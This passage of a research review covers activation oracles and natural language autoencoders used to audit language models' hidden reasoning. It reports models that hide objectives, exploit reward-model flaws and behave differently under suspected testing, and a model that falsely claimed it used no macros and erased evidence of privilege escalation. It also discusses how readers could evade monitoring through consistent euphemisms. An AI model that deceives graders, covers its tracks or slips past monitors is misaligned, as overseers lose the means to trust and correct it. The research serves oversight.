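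The researchers then tested the oracles on information that was in the subject's parameters but not in its prompt. In one test, they used versions of Gemma fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, they fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, with six facts about each, then gave the models only a name and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favorite food. The oracles for the three open models were right about 14 percent of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 35 percent. The fine-tuned open models answered over 80 percent of such questions correctly when asked directly, so their oracles missed most of the information the models could provide. That may partly be because the name alone doesn't bring all six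 facts into the activations.

### Reading the activation or guessing the text

An oracle can also give a right answer without learning anything about the subject's thinking. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. In text inversion, the oracle reconstructs the text around the activation and answers from that, which it can do because much of its training consists of predicting nearby tokens. The oracle is also a capable language model, so it can sometimes work out the answer by itself. In the paper's tests, the oracles' answers were often too vague to check, and when pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently made things up.

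*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested whether activations add information by giving the reader the subject's original text without any activations. On some tasks, the reader seemed to gain nothing from the activations that it couldn't get from the text, so an auditor could read the text instead, or have a model read it.

When the reader is weaker than the subject, it is easier to rule out that the reader solved the problem itself instead of extracting the subject's answer. Suppose a reader that plays chess badly fails to identify certain positions as wins in fifteen moves when given the board, but reliably does so from the subject's activations. It can't have reconstructed the positions and solved them, so it must have got the answers from the subject. When a model reads its own activations, the same success is ambiguous, because the model could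 have solved the positions again.

Bauer and colleagues built training questions that are harder to answer by text inversion. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a subject's written reasoning in two and ask something about the second part that would be hard to guess from the first. The oracle received activations from the first part only. Switching to these questions raised the score on their benchmark, where 0 is chance, from 0.244 to 0.310, and all their changes together raised it to 0.435. The correct answers come from what the subject went on to write, so a less capable model could in principle write such questions about a stronger subject if it could follow the reasoning.

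They also found that some reported failures came from the way researchers scored the oracles. Oracles based on Qwen tended to answer "No" to everything. In one test, the oracle had to say whether the subject was flattering the user, and this tendency gave it an accuracy of 50 percent, the same as guessing. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, and ranking the cases by that probability put a true case above a false one 83 percent of the time.

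### Confidence and blind spots

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that their oracles often guess wrong and don't express uncertainty. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) looked for a way to tell correct answers from wrong ones. They tested four oracles of 8 to 27 billion parameters on the secret-word task, using 20 possible words, and compared five confidence measures on 6,000 samples per oracle.

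The oracles' ratings of their own confidence, from 0 to 100, didn't separate correct answers from wrong ones. The Gemma 2 9B oracle wrote "100" nearly every time. Across the four oracles, a correct answer got a higher rating than a wrong one 40 to 53 percent of the time, where 50 percent is chance. Asking the same question twenty times and using the frequency of the most common answer as the confidence score raised this to between 72 and 89 percent. Bauer and colleagues used a similar filter on their version of the task, accepting a word only if at least eight of ten samples agreed on it. This raised accuracy from 47 to 94 percent but discarded four fifths of the cases.

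The best method was to compare the probabilities the oracle assigned to the 20 candidate words instead of using its free-text answers. This raised accuracy from 22–43 percent to 53–65 percent. Most of the wrong free-text answers were words like "secret" or "password", and in a third to a half of those cases the comparison found the right word. The free-text answers therefore left out information that was reflected in the oracles' probabilities. However, the method needs a list of candidates, which an auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal doesn't have.

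*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports a more worrying kind of omission, in which training an oracle on a model that hides a word can make the oracle less likely to name that word. Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 8B to hide one of five words, then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. They expected each oracle to be especially good at reading its own copy. On the copies that gave hints most readily, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the hidden word 94 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for oracles trained on a copy hiding a different word and 35 percent for those trained on a copy hiding the same word.

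A simple classifier could still identify the word from the oracle's own activations far more often than chance, and undoing the fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 partly restored the oracle's ability to say it. The oracle probably learned to ignore traces of the word because they were present throughout training and never helped answer a question. The effect was smaller for subjects trained to refuse questions about the word, and the study covers one model and five words.

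If this happens with hidden goals too, a reader trained on a new model could learn to overlook information that is always present in that model's activations. A weaker reader wouldn't automatically be safer, since it also has to be trained on the subject's activations. Training on an earlier version of the subject could help, as it did with the original Qwen, but only if the earlier version didn't already have the hidden goal.

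### Who reads a model best

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* compared readers directly to test its "privileged access hypothesis", that a model trained to explain its own internals does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. The subject was Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained each reader on the subject's SAE features and their Neuronpedia descriptions, then tested it on 1,550 new features.

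They also tested the readers on two kinds of input that weren't in the training data. Full activations contain everything the subject represents at a token, which may be dozens of features. Activation differences come from pairs of sentences that differ in one fact, such as a city's name. The table gives explanation scores, multiplied by 100.

| Reader | New SAE features | Full activations | Activation differences |
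|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the subject) | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained projection | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random projection | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Nearest training feature | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

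The two rows for the 70B reader differ only in the starting values of its projection matrix. In one, the values were random. In the other, the researchers first ran both models on the same texts and adjusted the matrix until the subject's converted activations were close to the 70B model's own. This made the score on full activations 2.7 times as high without making the reader any more capable. The researchers used a less resource-intensive kind of fine-tuning for the 70B reader than for most of the others, but this doesn't explain its low scores, since the subject scored 50.6 when they trained it the same way.

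Even with the better projection, the 70B reader did worse on full activations than a method that just finds the most similar feature in the training data and copies its description. But on new SAE features, the kind of input it had trained on, it scored as well as the subject. The reader could clearly describe what Llama 3.1 8B represents, but it lacked a translation that still worked on unfamiliar kinds of activation.

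Similarity between the two models' activations predicted these results better than size did. The researchers measured how closely each reader's activations followed the same pattern as the subject's along the subject's features. The figure was 94 percent for Llama 3 8B, 89 percent for the Instruct version, 54 percent for the 70B model with the better projection and 0.1 percent for Qwen. The readers' scores on full activations fall in the same order. However, Qwen might have done better if it had been given the pre-trained projection that helped the 70B reader so much.

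Llama 3 8B, a separate release with the same design and similar training, read the subject's activations as well as the subject did. So closely related models share whatever advantage a model has in reading its own activations. This is encouraging for anyone who doesn't want to rely on a possibly deceptive model's account of itself, since a trusted, closely related model might do just as well. The experiment doesn't show whether a much smaller related model would, because every Llama reader had at least as many parameters as the subject.

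The appendix comes slightly closer to testing a weaker reader, with Llama 3.1 8B describing features of Gemma 2 9B. A language model judged how well each new description matched the existing one. Llama scored 34 percent, Gemma scored 43 percent on itself, and Gemma's instruction-tuned version scored 57 percent. Copying the nearest feature's description scored 33 percent, so reading the activations gained Llama almost nothing. But a difference of one billion parameters is weak evidence of a difference in capability, and the mismatch between model families could account for the whole gap. Similarity to the subject isn't the only factor either, since the instruction-tuned version beat a reader identical to the subject, presumably because it was better at following the instruction to describe something.

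### When the weaker model predicts the stronger one

The study's other two tasks are more informative about capability because the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B explain each other as well as themselves. Qwen was the stronger explainer overall. In one task, the subject answered multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer had to predict what the subject would answer without the hint. In the other, called activation patching, the researchers replaced some of the subject's activations with ones from a different sentence, and the explainer had to predict the effect on the next word. The table shows the percentage of predictions that were exactly right.

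| Subject | Explainer | Removing a hint | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B | 83.4 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 48.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | 56.7 | 41.7 |

Each model was best at explaining itself, but the two gaps aren't the same size. A rough calculation can separate the effect of explaining oneself from the effect of being a better explainer. Let *P* be the advantage any model has in explaining itself, and *A* Qwen's general advantage over Llama. When Qwen is the subject, Qwen has both advantages, and when Llama is the subject they work against each other. On the hint task this gives

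P + A = 83.4 − 58.1 = 25.3

P − A = 63.8 − 56.7 = 7.1

so *P* is 16.2 points and *A* is 9.1. For activation patching, *P* is 8.4 and *A* is 1.5. On both tasks a model's advantage in explaining itself was larger than the difference in ability between these two models. A weaker model explaining a stronger one suffers from both, while a stronger model explaining a weaker one can make up for part of *P* with its greater ability. The calculation assumes that the two effects simply add, and it covers only one pair of models, whose hints the researchers worded differently. It is still one of the few measurements in which a weaker model explains a stronger one and the reverse.

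Much of *P* does not come from reading activations. On the hint task, the explainer received only text. On activation patching, the researchers also trained each model to explain itself without the inserted activation. Qwen's score on itself fell from 64.0 to 59.9, still higher than the 54.1 Llama scored on Qwen with the activation. Llama scored 45.2 on itself without the activation, higher than the 41.7 Qwen scored on Llama with it. A fine-tuned copy of a model is good at predicting that model's answers because it tends to give similar answers itself.

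That kind of advantage would probably matter more with a larger capability gap. Being able to answer a hard question helps an explainer predict what a strong model will answer. A much weaker explainer can't answer the question, so it would depend almost entirely on what it could read from the activations.

### A small reader on larger subjects

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) comes closest to directly testing a small reader on large subjects. It used one reader for subjects from several model families, with a new adapter trained for each. The adapter is much more complex than a single matrix, with about 241 million parameters. It turns one activation into 64 artificial embeddings, which are placed before the question.

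Training has two stages. In the first, the reader stays fixed, and the adapter learns to turn an activation into embeddings from which the reader can reproduce the original text. In the second, the researchers train the adapter and fine-tune the reader together on about 950,000 questions and answers about the texts.

The test had 1,500 questions. About half were about facts in short passages from Wikipedia, and the rest were about the content, tone or main point of other short texts. The table shows how well the reader's answers matched the reference answers on ROUGE-L, which measures shared sequences of words, and BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning.

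| Reader | Subject | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.266 | 0.354 |
| Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | 0.269 | 0.355 |
| Qwen3 4B | Yi 1.5 34B | 0.299 | 0.377 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.239 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.283 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.296 | 0.388 |

With the reader fixed at 4 billion parameters, scores were highest for the largest subject, so these results don't show that subjects become harder to read as they grow. With the subject fixed, larger readers generally did better, though most of the improvement in BERTScore came between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The threshold view would predict both results.

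The small reader also did nearly as well as the subjects' own readers. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.379 on its own activations, only 0.010 more than the Qwen reader half its size, and for Gemma 3 4B there was no clear difference. For Gemma 3 12B, using the 4B reader cut the second stage of training from 26.5 to 11.6 GPU-hours per pass through the data, with slightly higher error in predicting the answers. On questions about specific facts, however, a subject's own reader almost always did better. The researchers didn't train Yi 34B to read its own activations, so it is unknown how much the small reader missed where the difference in size was greatest.

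This seems to conflict with the Llama experiment, where readers from outside the subject's immediate family did very badly on full activations. Training probably explains the difference. The Llama readers trained only on single features before being tested on full activations, whereas the Qwen reader trained on full activations and had a large adapter to translate them. The 70B reader also matched the subject on the kind of input it had trained on. Enough training on another model's activations may therefore make up for part of the advantage a model has in reading itself. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* had less success when it used Ministral to read Llama 3, and concluded that reading across families needed more work.

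The answers were also not very good in absolute terms. Two language models compared a sample of them with the original texts and graded them from 0 to 5. On factual questions, about two thirds of the answers scored at least 3 for topic, but only 24 to 30 percent did for accuracy of detail. On questions about a text's main point, only 4 to 6 percent did. One text reported that Syria was withdrawing security forces from parts of Lebanon. The reader described Lebanese forces entering a refugee camp to keep out Palestinians, and an auditor who saw only this answer would have no reason to doubt it.

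### What the small reader didn't have to understand

Yi 34B has more than eight times as many parameters as its reader, Qwen3 4B, but the gap in capability is probably much smaller than that suggests. Yi 1.5 came out in 2024 and Qwen3 4B in 2025, and small models improved quickly in between. On some tasks the reader may well be more capable.

Even if Yi were far more capable in general, there would be no capability gap on these questions. The texts were at most 64 tokens long. A typical one reads "Bacqueville is a commune in the Eure department in Normandy in northern France", and the question is which country the place is in. A 4B model could answer that from the text alone.

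The reference answers have the same limitation. Qwen3 14B generated them from the texts, so they contain only what a 14B model could extract from those texts. If Yi's activations had encoded something subtler about a passage and the reader had decoded it correctly, the answer would have scored lower than a plain one because it would have matched the reference less closely.

The first stage of training also deliberately teaches text inversion. This works well for these questions because the answer is in the text. It is much less useful to an auditor, who already has the text and wants to know what the subject concluded from it. Even if a weak reader recovers a difficult proof word for word, it still has to understand the proof.

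The experiment shows that a small model can learn to translate another model's activations well enough to recover roughly what a simple text was about. Reading a stronger model requires this ability, and it wasn't obvious that it would work across model families. But the experiment doesn't show that a reader can report a conclusion it couldn't have reached on its own. To test that, researchers would need questions that the subject answers correctly and the reader gets wrong even when given the full text. They could then check whether access to the subject's activations helps the reader. They would also need training answers that a weak model couldn't have written, or the reader could go wrong in the same way as the reporter in the vault example.

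## Audits of frontier models read by copies of themselves

Anthropic has no stronger model to read the activations of its newest model, so it uses a copy of that model. The copy starts with every concept the subject has learned, which removes the capability gap, but it also inherits the subject's flaws.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Most trained readers learn from activations whose correct descriptions researchers already know, but nobody knows the correct description of a frontier model's unspoken reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gets around this by having one model describe an activation and judging the description on whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it. Together the two models form a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An autoencoder compresses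 its input and then restores it, and in an NLA the compressed version is a few short paragraphs of English.

The reader and the reconstructor both start as copies of the subject. The reader receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which is cut off after the layer the activation came from, estimates the activation from the explanation alone.

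A copy of the subject model can't read the subject's activations without training. It has never encountered a mid-network activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. In the first stage of training, the researchers cut ordinary texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what came next. The reader then learned to produce these summaries from the subject's activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. Opus 4.5 saw only the text, so its summaries are another model's guesses about what the subject was tracking. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

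The second stage drops the summaries. The reader writes an explanation *z* of an activation *h*, and the reconstructor turns it into a new activation, AR(*z*). Reinforcement learning makes the reader more likely to write explanations that lead to close reconstructions, while ordinary training improves the reconstructor. Both reduce the same loss, the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation, averaged over many activations and explanations:

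L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

The researchers report their progress as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1. The NLAs typically reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of the second.

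The loss doesn't require the explanations to be true, or even readable. In early runs without the first stage, some readers gradually began producing garbled text while their scores rose. The first stage and a penalty for departing from the style learned in it keep the explanations in English.

The team trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The Opus NLA had the lowest FVE throughout, yet its explanations did best on four of five tests of whether they contained information that the activation should hold. The training budgets differed, so the results aren't a clean comparison across model sizes. But they show that a copy of a frontier model can still read the original's activations, and that a higher FVE doesn't necessarily mean more useful explanations.

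### What the Opus 4.6 audit found

Anthropic used NLAs in its safety audit of Opus 4.6 before releasing the model. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the explanations referred to Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They examined five such transcripts, each with a different language. In all five, the explanations repeatedly named that language long before the model used it, and hardly ever named any other foreign language.

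The model seemed fixated on working out the user's "real" native language. The team guessed that it had learned this from faulty training examples, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is the most convincing of the case studies because the training data can be checked without trusting the reader model.

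In another case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to an output, supported this, because a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, and the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. The graphs don't confirm this conclusion, which rests on the explanations alone.

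The researchers also tested whether editing an explanation could change the model's behavior. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a formula in the instructions that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. In an explanation that mentioned the reward, they changed "rewarded" to "penalized". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to Opus 4.6's activation at a single token. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. The effect is evidence that the explanation captured something the model was using, although the original behavior was fragile and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

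### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

A safety test reveals little about a model that behaves well only because it recognizes the test. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning in one transcript never mentioned a test. But an explanation of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

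To measure how often the explanations referred to being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations at 50 random tokens of each transcript and flagged the transcript if a language model judged that any of them did. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this flagged 26 percent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16 percent of tests for destructive actions such as deleting important files. The model never voiced suspicion in the destructive-action tests. Below 1 percent of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai were flagged.

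If the 50 explanations were independent, each would need only a 0.6 percent chance of mentioning a test to produce the figure of 26 percent, since 1 − 0.994⁵⁰ is about 0.26. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the model suspected a test 26 percent of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using these rates only to compare one set of transcripts with another.

Nobody can observe directly whether a model suspects a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect its suspicion. Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests lowered the rate at which the NLA flagged suspicion, or left it unchanged, on all eleven sets they tried. Strengthening the subject's internal representation of being tested raised the rate, and weakening it lowered the rate. On the blackmail test, however, the model voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the NLA flagged. A sample of fifty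 tokens could easily miss a short remark in a long response, but explanations of tokens right next to the remark didn't mention a test either. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a missing flag that the model didn't suspect a test.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that something in the activations distinguishes tests from real use, but argues that this need not be a belief about being tested. A representation of artificial-sounding prompts, or of the way benchmarks format their questions, would respond to the same changes.

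*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) provides a partly independent check. Its Jacobian lens uses the subject's own weights, without a reader to write explanations, to calculate which words an activation makes the subject more likely to write, immediately or later. Gurnee and colleagues scored activations of Opus 4.6 by how strongly they promoted "fictional" and "simulation" compared with a hundred unrelated words. An activation that the NLA had flagged scored higher than an unflagged one about 85 percent of the time, so the reader probably didn't invent the suspicion. But an artificial-sounding prompt could also promote the word "fictional", so this result doesn't resolve the objection.

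### A hidden objective in an older model

Anthropic also ran a test in which the researchers knew the right answer. They used a version of Haiku 3.5 that an earlier team had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's responses during training. It had learned of 52 such flaws from documents describing a fictional Oxford study, and a second stage of training had taught it to exploit most of them and hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because the fictional study claimed that reward models preferred this. An AI auditor had to discover the motive behind this behavior.

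| Role | Model | Ability compared with the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Modified Claude Haiku 3.5 | – |
| Reader and reconstructor | Copies of the subject | Equal |
| Auditor | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Much greater |
| Grader of the auditor's reports | Claude Opus 4.6 | Much greater |

Without access to the subject's training data, auditors found the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and found an explanation that mentioned known reward model biases. SAE features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the motive. When the auditor could search only the documents from the first stage of training, it often found the fictional study almost immediately, and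 the NLA gave no benefit.

The result depends on which layer the NLA reads. The researchers used a layer just before the model's midpoint because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but never reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar objective wouldn't know which layer to choose, and would have to train NLAs on several layers or risk missing the objective.

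The auditor in the experiment, Sonnet 4.6, was also far more capable than the subject, Haiku 3.5, so it could plan a good investigation and recognize the motive once an explanation mentioned it. If the subject were a new best model, the auditor would be at most as capable as the subject. Even if a copy of the subject can put a difficult idea into words, the auditor, whether a person or a model, still has to understand the explanation.

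### Later audits and the Oracle Lens

NLAs have since become a regular part of Anthropic's audits. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (short commands that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA explanations described that line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes another case, in which an early version of the same model found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer system and then removed the evidence. The explanations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs revealed cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its own output mentioned.

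In both Mythos cases, the transcript showed the suspicious act and the NLA supplied the motive. That is useful because a false declaration could also be a careless mistake, but the transcript can't confirm the motive.

Bazzani and Mossing looked for hidden knowledge that they could verify. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify, from a text, a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. They then asked again, replacing the text with NLA explanations of Qwen's own activations on it. They tried 32 wordings of each question, and Qwen was more accurate with the explanations in nearly every case. The explanations therefore contained information that Qwen had picked up from the text but couldn't report when asked directly.

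Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both were given only the original text. Anyone studying Qwen could therefore get much of this information by asking a stronger model. There is no stronger model to ask when the subject is itself the strongest, which is when an NLA would be most valuable. Such a test is also hardest to build in that case, because researchers need facts that they know and the model can't state.

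Gurnee and colleagues outline a related method, the Oracle Lens, in which the reader writes a set of phrases instead of paragraphs. The researchers estimate a vector for each of many common words by averaging the subject's activations just before it would write that word. They then train a reconstructor to produce such a vector for any phrase. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the reader, called the oracle, to propose a few phrases whose vectors add up to the activation as closely as possible. Because each phrase has its own vector, researchers could in principle add that vector to the subject's activations, or remove it, and check whether the subject's behavior changes as they would expect from the phrase.

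*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) reports that the original Oracle Lens used a trained copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 as its oracle. If that oracle described Haiku 4.5's own activations, this was another case of a model reading itself. Much of the work by Gurnee and colleagues concerns Sonnet 4.5, a larger model, but the oracle's size alone doesn't establish that it read a larger model's activations.

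### False claims and summaries of the text

NLA explanations contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean history, the Opus 4.6 reader named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. About 64 percent of its claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28 percent of claims about people or other named things and 24 percent of claims about specific details. Haiku 4.5 checked the claims. Although it is weaker than Opus 4.6, it could do this because it only had to compare each claim with the text, but it couldn't have checked a claim about what Opus was thinking.

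Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes and give more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, because such claims are more often true. They also found that removing a true claim from an explanation worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although this finding seems to suggest that training would gradually remove them.

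One reason may be that a reconstructor can do well without learning anything about the subject's reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing trained one on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA. Much of a good score could therefore come from repeating or summarizing the text, which an auditor already has. Anthropic's NLAs can't copy everything, because they train on texts longer than the explanations, but they sometimes quote whole sentences.

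*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites further evidence from Audrey Anurin, who tested publicly released NLAs and concluded that they act largely as summarizers. One model's reconstructor could still use explanations written by another model's reader, though it lost roughly 20 to 60 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning. If an explanation works almost as well for a different model, much of it is probably about the text.

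*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the philosophical objection that identifying an activation is different from explaining it. Suppose an explanation first lists the apologetic words that set off a state, such as "sorry", and then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. An auditor wants to know the second half, but the first half may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. Replacing the second half with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

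Denamganaï tested this distinction on an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The experiment treated the NLA's own explanation of a conversation as the true account and compared it with rival accounts. The reconstructor turned each account into an activation, which was then compared with the real one. The true account's activation was closer in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other conversations. Against rivals with one false claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", it was closer only 60.2 percent of the time (n = 35 conversations, standard error 6.7 points). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 47 to 73 percent, which includes the 50 percent expected by chance.

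One false word barely increases the reconstructor's error because it moves the guess nearly at right angles to the existing error. The guess typically points about 22 degrees away from the real activation, and changing one word moves it by about 1.6 degrees. The new error is therefore about √(22² + 1.6²), or 22.06 degrees. This matches the average increase of 0.06 degrees that Denamganaï measured for false rivals. Substituting an account of a different conversation added about 24 degrees. Even a light rewording that kept every claim added 1.78 degrees, far more than the false claim did.

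The test favored the reconstruction score in that the reconstructor had trained with the reader and the comparison used the real activation, which a human auditor can't interpret. But the test may also have understated how well the score works, because it assumed that the original explanations were true. NLAs invent many details, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims. The study also covers only one small model and only claims about the conversation. Still, it gives little reason to use the reconstruction score to decide whether a particular sentence is true.

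Bazzani and Mossing substantially improved the accuracy of explanations by adding a short final phase of training in which Opus 4.8 rewarded accurate claims about the text and penalized inaccurate ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged. A weaker judge could probably score these claims too, because it can check them against the text, but no judge can reward accurate claims about the subject's thinking without knowing what the subject was thinking.

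Longer training isn't a solution either. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, scores on all the tests they tracked improved over the first 100 steps. After that, explanations became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a math problem, and less informative about a book's period, even as reconstruction kept improving. The reader may have replaced useful information with details that helped the reconstructor more.

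### Cost and things that can't be put into words

Raising the FVE of an NLA for Gemma 3 27B from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads. Explaining one activation per token in a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, so auditors have to choose which parts to examine.

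Averaging the activations over many tokens and explaining the average takes less compute than explaining each token separately, but how well it works depends on how the information is spread across the tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried it on models that were hiding a secret word and on transcripts where Qwen had made up a fact without saying so. The secret word appeared in the explanations mostly at the start of a response, so averaging diluted it. Signs of the made-up fact were present throughout the passage, and averaging made them easier to find.

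A model may also be unable to put some of what it represents into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off. The model may be unable to state the trigger even when researchers can detect it by other means. In that case, using an explainer as capable as the subject doesn't help, because the subject can't state the trigger either.

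### Whether to trust a copy

Asking a model about its intentions is unlikely to help if it is willing to deceive its developers. Anthropic's researchers think that readers "may report honestly even if the target model would have been dishonest", because a reader's reward depends on how much of the activation it conveys to the reconstructor. If an activation represents a plan to mislead a grader and the explanation omits it, the reconstructor has less information and the reward falls. The researchers also think that a reader is less able to embellish than a model answering questions about a whole conversation, because the reader sees only one activation.

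The hidden-objective test provides some support. The subject had learned to conceal its motive, and the reader started as a copy of it, yet the explanations sometimes revealed the motive. It isn't clear that this information came from the activations. The copy had also learned about the fictional Oxford study, so it could have taken an activation related to chocolate in a recipe and supplied the rest from memory. That would still help an auditor, since the copy's memory matches the subject's. But a weaker, trusted model that had never learned about the study might not do as well with the same activations.

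The incentive for honesty is also weak for anything that is the same in every activation, or that appears only rarely. Suppose each activation is the sum of a constant part *c* and a part that varies. The reconstructor can learn *c* during training and add it to every guess, so the reader gains nothing by mentioning it. A goal that left the same trace at every token would be part of *c*. Something similar may have happened in Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment with hidden words, where readers seemed to learn to ignore a trace that was always present. A plan that is active only in certain situations would be easier to catch, but if those situations are rare in the training text, the reader would be penalized very little for leaving it out.

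The reader could also use misleading words consistently. If it always wrote "careful formatting" when an activation represented hiding something from a grader, the reconstructor could learn what the phrase stood for, and the reconstruction would be just as good. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. But these tests wouldn't detect a euphemism, because a paraphrase or translation of "careful formatting" would still mean the same thing to the reconstructor.

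There is no evidence that any reader has done this, but an experiment that Denamganaï describes suggests that reconstruction training wouldn't prevent it. The experiment used deliberately false summaries in the first stage of training an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. By the end of the second stage, the NLA's FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA, although a language model judged only 0.7 percent of its claims plausible. The normal NLA's figure was also low, at 7.6 percent. The false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may account for much of the FVE, but reconstruction training did almost nothing to make the explanations true.

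*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* compares the problem to an experiment on human introspection. Psychologists asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Many didn't notice and explained a choice they hadn't made. The psychologists knew these explanations were wrong because they had recorded the original choice. The language-switching case had a comparable record in the training data, but there may be none for a production model's intentions.

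Anthropic treats NLA explanations as hypotheses and looks for other evidence before fully trusting them. This works well for language switching or a misreported sum, but according to the philosophical critique, it works least well for strategic deception, where other evidence is hardest to find. A better test of the reader's honesty would use a subject trained to mislead its reader as well as its users. The modified Haiku 3.5 had learned to hide its motive in conversation, but its training had not involved a model that would read its activations.

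## Training a strong model to explain itself from weaker labels

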